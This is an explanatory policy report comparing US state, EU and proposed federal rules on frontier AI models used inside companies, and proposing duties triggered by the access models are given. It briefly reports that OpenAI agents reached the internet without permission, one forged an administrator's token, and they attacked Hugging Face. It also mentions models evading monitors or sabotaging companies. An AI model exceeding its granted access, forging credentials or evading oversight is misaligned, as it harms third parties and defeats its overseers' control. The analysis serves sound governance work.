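The three state laws share most of their wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026, but the main duties in its law don't start until 2028.

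All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Is internal use covered? | What the developer reports, and to whom | Do access or permissions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training a large model; giving it to a third party triggers a public report | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Summaries of internal risk, normally every three months, and incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Only through the developer's own safety plan |
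| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus a filing before developing, releasing or operating a model in the state | Yes, with the same gap | The same summaries, and incidents within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Only through the developer's own safety plan |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | Yes, with the same gap | The same summaries to the state's emergency agency; incidents within 72 hours to the agency and the attorney general | The auditor assesses internal controls |
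| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a model on the market, or putting a system into service, including for the developer's own use | Probably, but untested | A safety framework, model reports and serious incidents, to EU regulators | Yes, under the code: new tools can require a new assessment |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developing a large system for use in commerce; release without taking part is banned | Arguably | Code, training data and weights, to the Department of Energy on request | No |

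### Internal use under the state laws

*California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification. Restricted release therefore also counts as deployment, unless the third party has the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. By the time a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and a summary of the developer's risk assessments.

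The law requires no such report for internal use, but a large developer must publish a general safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

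None of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word might refer to how long staff use the model, how much work it does or how far the company depends on the results. A company could run a thousand copies of a research agent for one night and argue that this was a brief experiment.

The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness. A developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not specify how to assess that risk. The developer must follow its published plan and may not make materially misleading statements about the risk. But Delaney and colleagues note that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer can comply with a plan that commits it to very little.

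A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

California's definition of a reportable incident is almost as narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody has reported damage near that scale from the Hugging Face attack. The attack could therefore qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. One agent forged an administrator's token, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough.

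The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill, would lower this reporting threshold by making theft of weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt.

### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bans a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. This duty begins before release. The statement lists the company, its owners and people to contact, but does not cover which models the company is using or what they can reach.

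New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would cost them less than 0.2 per cent of it.

Illinois became the first state to require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a significant new obligation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois strengthened companies' duties to let staff report concerns internally.

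Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act and check whether the developer has followed the rules, including those on internal use. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The audit should catch a developer that ignores its own safety plan, but not one whose plan is weak, because it measures compliance.

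### Internal use under European law

The EU AI Act treats models and the systems built from them differently. A developer's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model "on the market", which sounds like release. But a developer can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for the developer's own use.

Under the act's Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that companies use internally for real work, because a company normally has to connect a model to tools and infrastructure to make it useful.

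The recital also has an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might claim this exception for an agent that tidies its code, but would have more trouble doing so for an agent that helps train the next model the developer plans to sell.

The act also exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that using a system to speed up the development of a commercial model doesn't qualify, because the purpose is to make a product. A second exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but it shouldn't apply once the company relies on the system for its work. These readings are sensible but untested. They also concern systems put into service in the EU, so they may not cover a model that an American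 company uses only in the US.

The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, comes closer to the view that danger depends on what a system can reach. Its definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself, according to Delaney and colleagues. Signatories must protect against models that copy themselves outside the company's systems or sabotage the company. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models.

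A signatory to the code must reassess a model when the computation used to train or run it, or its affordances, change enough. The signatory must also update its report on the model when the model's capabilities change materially. The code lists "access to additional tools" as a possible cause of such a change, so an update may be required even if the weights stay the same.

But the developer decides whether a change is material. If a regulator decided that an internal model was not on the market, the developer would have to provide only its general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, not the detailed report on the model.

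### The proposed federal law

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a system until they had complied. The bill defines release as giving anyone access "outside the custody of the developer".

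The bill would fine a covered developer at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part, whether or not it had released anything. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far in concluding that the bill has no way to enforce its rules on a system that stays inside the company.

They are right about the practical difficulty, though. The department can't ask for the weights of a model it doesn't know about, and it may have no reason to ask about a purely internal one. It is also unclear whether a company's own research tool is "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires.

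### How internal models escape the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three recurring gaps in these laws and bills. One is that it is sometimes unclear whether a rule covers internal use, as with the word "extensively" and the research exemptions.

The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, while the company keeps changing the model. Suppose a company assesses an agent in January. Throughout February it retrains the agent on its own code, adds tools and connects it to other agents. Each change is small and the company calls none of them material, but by March the agent can do far more than it could when it was assessed. The next quarterly summary may mention this, but it will give the company's view and need not include the test results.

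The last gap is that regulators have less information about internal models than about public ones. They can learn about a public model without the developer's help, from sources such as user complaints and outside researchers' tests. To establish that the law applies to an internal model, a regulator often needs to know how powerful the model is and what it does, but the regulator has no right to demand those facts until the law applies. New York's filing requirement partly solves this problem, because the state will at least know which companies to ask.

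These are gaps in the text of the laws. California's law had been in force for less than a year by December 2026, and its first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how companies behave under it.

### Proposals for reporting internal use

Delaney and colleagues propose a single report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the use was safe. A released model would need a report too if staff had a version with wider access or fewer safeguards.

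The report would list the model's uses and permissions, what the monitoring covers and how well it worked in tests. A section on employees would give the number of people at each level of access and describe how the company vets them. That section would go to regulators in confidence, since it could show a dishonest employee where the defences are weak.

Charnock and colleagues would require disclosure for any model that carries out "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the company's research, its development of AI or the systems it runs on. The requirement would apply whether or not the public could also use the model. It would therefore still cover a research agent after its developer put the same model on sale, whereas rules about unreleased models might not.

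They want developers to disclose which uses they forbid, such as letting a model put code into live products by itself. Developers would also report how many staff have access and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. That share would show more about the risk than the share of code that Claude writes, which Anthropic puts at 80 per cent, because a model's mistakes matter less if somebody competent catches them.

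Neither proposal is law, but the state laws give developers enough freedom over what their summaries contain that a company could adopt either one without new legislation.

### Company rules

Companies had already accepted some duties that apply before release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments secured safety commitments from 16 AI companies. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The phrase "as appropriate" gives companies much discretion over the assessments before and during training.

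The large developers also have frameworks of their own. Delaney and colleagues describe the versions in force in April 2026:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". This combines ability with access, because a model has such an opportunity only if the company lets it do important work.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes protections for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. What the model does inside the company therefore matters directly.
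- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that can withstand hostile people inside or outside the company, as well as misaligned models. This sets out what the safeguards must survive, and not when the duty begins.

The table sorts these rules and the laws by what sets off the duty.

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Release | The states' public reports on new models; the federal bill's ban on release by developers that don't take part |
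| Ability, or training computation as a stand-in for it | The 10^26 threshold in the state laws and the federal bill |
| Access or internal use | The European code's updates for new tools; the states' reviews before "extensive" internal use; Google DeepMind's protections for high-stakes internal uses |
| Ability and access together | Anthropic's threshold for sabotage opportunities |
| Any stage | The Seoul commitments |

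Training computation is the easiest of these criteria to measure. It can show that a model deserves attention, but not which of its uses deserve it, because a chat assistant and a research agent built from the same weights have the same training computation.

Company rules can change faster than laws, which helps when the technology is moving quickly. But the company that wrote a rule can also weaken it. The state laws limit this a little by requiring large developers to follow the plans they publish. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

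### What a rule triggered by affordances would require

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. A full rule of this kind might work as follows:

1. The law would cover models above some level of ability, so that nobody had to report a spam filter.
2. It would list the kinds of access that matter most. These might include changing training code, starting training runs, reading model weights, altering the software that monitors agents, and reaching the internet directly or through another system.
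3. Before giving a covered model any of these, the operator would test what the model could reach from there and write down why the arrangement was safe.
4. The operator would tell the regulator about the new kind of access, keep logs, and be able to remove the access quickly.
5. If an agent reached something nobody had granted it, the operator would report that too, even if no harm followed.

If staff could only question a model in a text window, it would create no duties beyond the first step. It would need an assessment before it could edit the company's monitoring software, whether the model was secret or already on sale.

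The fifth step is necessary because AI systems can reach things they have no permission to use. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet when they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that covered only granted access would not have applied to that part of their behaviour. Under the fifth step, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, when one of its teams saw agents getting online without permission. A report might not have prevented the attack, but a regulator could have asked why the tests were continuing.

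The rule would also have to specify who is responsible when a customer connects a released model to its own network. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, recommends in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) dividing responsibility according to who controls the models, permissions and applications. A bank that gives its passwords to an agent would then be responsible for that decision, and the developer would be responsible for the model's known tendencies.

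Few governments seem ready to enforce such a rule. Of the 24 countries the conference's report examined, fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements under an indicator that includes limits on permissions. The figure is only a rough guide, because the indicator also covers other ways of reducing risk and the assessment used only public information.

### Permissions change every day

Engineers constantly add and remove a model's permissions, so a company that had to report every change would spend most of its time filing reports. It might also stop running useful safety experiments, because many of them deliberately give a model risky access.

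The rule would therefore have to cover kinds of access rather than individual permissions. A company might change 1,000 permissions in a week (an invented figure) without letting any agent do a new kind of thing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that access controls, logging and monitoring change more slowly than the models themselves. If so, an audit of what agents may reach would stay accurate for longer than a test of what the latest model can do. This is their professional judgement, not a measurement, and the controls may change faster at companies that use agents to rewrite their own systems.

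Small changes could still add up, as in the example of the agent assessed in January. An operator should therefore compare an agent's access with what it had at the last full assessment, rather than with its access the day before. A scheduled review every few months would catch changes that nobody thought important. For experiments, a regulator could approve a type of test once and let the company repeat it as long as the isolation stays the same.

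### Disclosure exposes secrets

A detailed account of internal use could give away research plans, and it could show an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads it, which actions the monitors miss. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same.

Most of this is an argument against publishing the information, not against giving it to a regulator or an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues would also let companies delay publishing facts that are sensitive only before a launch. California, New York and Illinois already exempt reports on internal use from their public-records laws. In Illinois, a developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

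These protections can weaken audits. An auditor who can't take notes may miss a contradiction between two long documents, and readers can't check conclusions when the evidence is secret, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

Companies may also fear that a regulator will dislike what it learns. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove this risk. It shouldn't, because one purpose of the rule is to find dangerous practices.

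### Regulators can't see inside companies

If a company gives an agent forbidden access and doesn't report it, a regulator may never find out. A rule about release is much easier to enforce, because a company can't sell a product to the public in secret. Kwon and Casper accept that rules based on what a system does would depend heavily on self-reporting. As an alternative, they mention limiting the total computation used to run a model. This would be easier to verify but might not reflect the danger, since writing a million harmless summaries could take more computation than running one agent with access to the weights.

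Three states already have partial remedies. New York will have a register of developers. California requires large developers to let staff who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously, and to tell those staff each month what the company has done about their concerns. Auditors in Illinois will be able to compare a company's claims with its records.

Outsiders have also found faults when companies let them in, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. British and American government testers examined unreleased versions of safety filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found general-purpose ways around the filters, which the companies used to improve them. But this access depended on the companies' invitation. A legal right of entry, like that of nuclear inspectors, would be more reliable, though a government would need to hire people with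 the expertise to use it.

Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. Kwon and Casper suggest fining companies in proportion to their revenue, or barring them from selling their models until they show that their internal use complies. Regulators can see releases but mostly can't see access, so barring sales would let them enforce rules about access by controlling release.

### Why duties at release are still needed

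A rule about affordances would miss some of the harm that release causes. If a developer sells a text-only chatbot to 100 million people, no copy of it gains a tool, so the sale might create no duty under such a rule. But some of those people will want help with fraud, and they will share whatever gets past the filters. The developer should have to test for this before the sale, so that it can fix the filters before customers use the product.

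The case for checking a model before release is even stronger when its weights can be downloaded. Nobody can recall the copies, so the last useful time to check the weights is before publication.

Customers also need information that they wouldn't get from a confidential report on internal use, such as the model's intended uses and the uses the developer advises against. A hospital choosing a model can't inspect the developer's records, so the public report at release may be its only source for this information.
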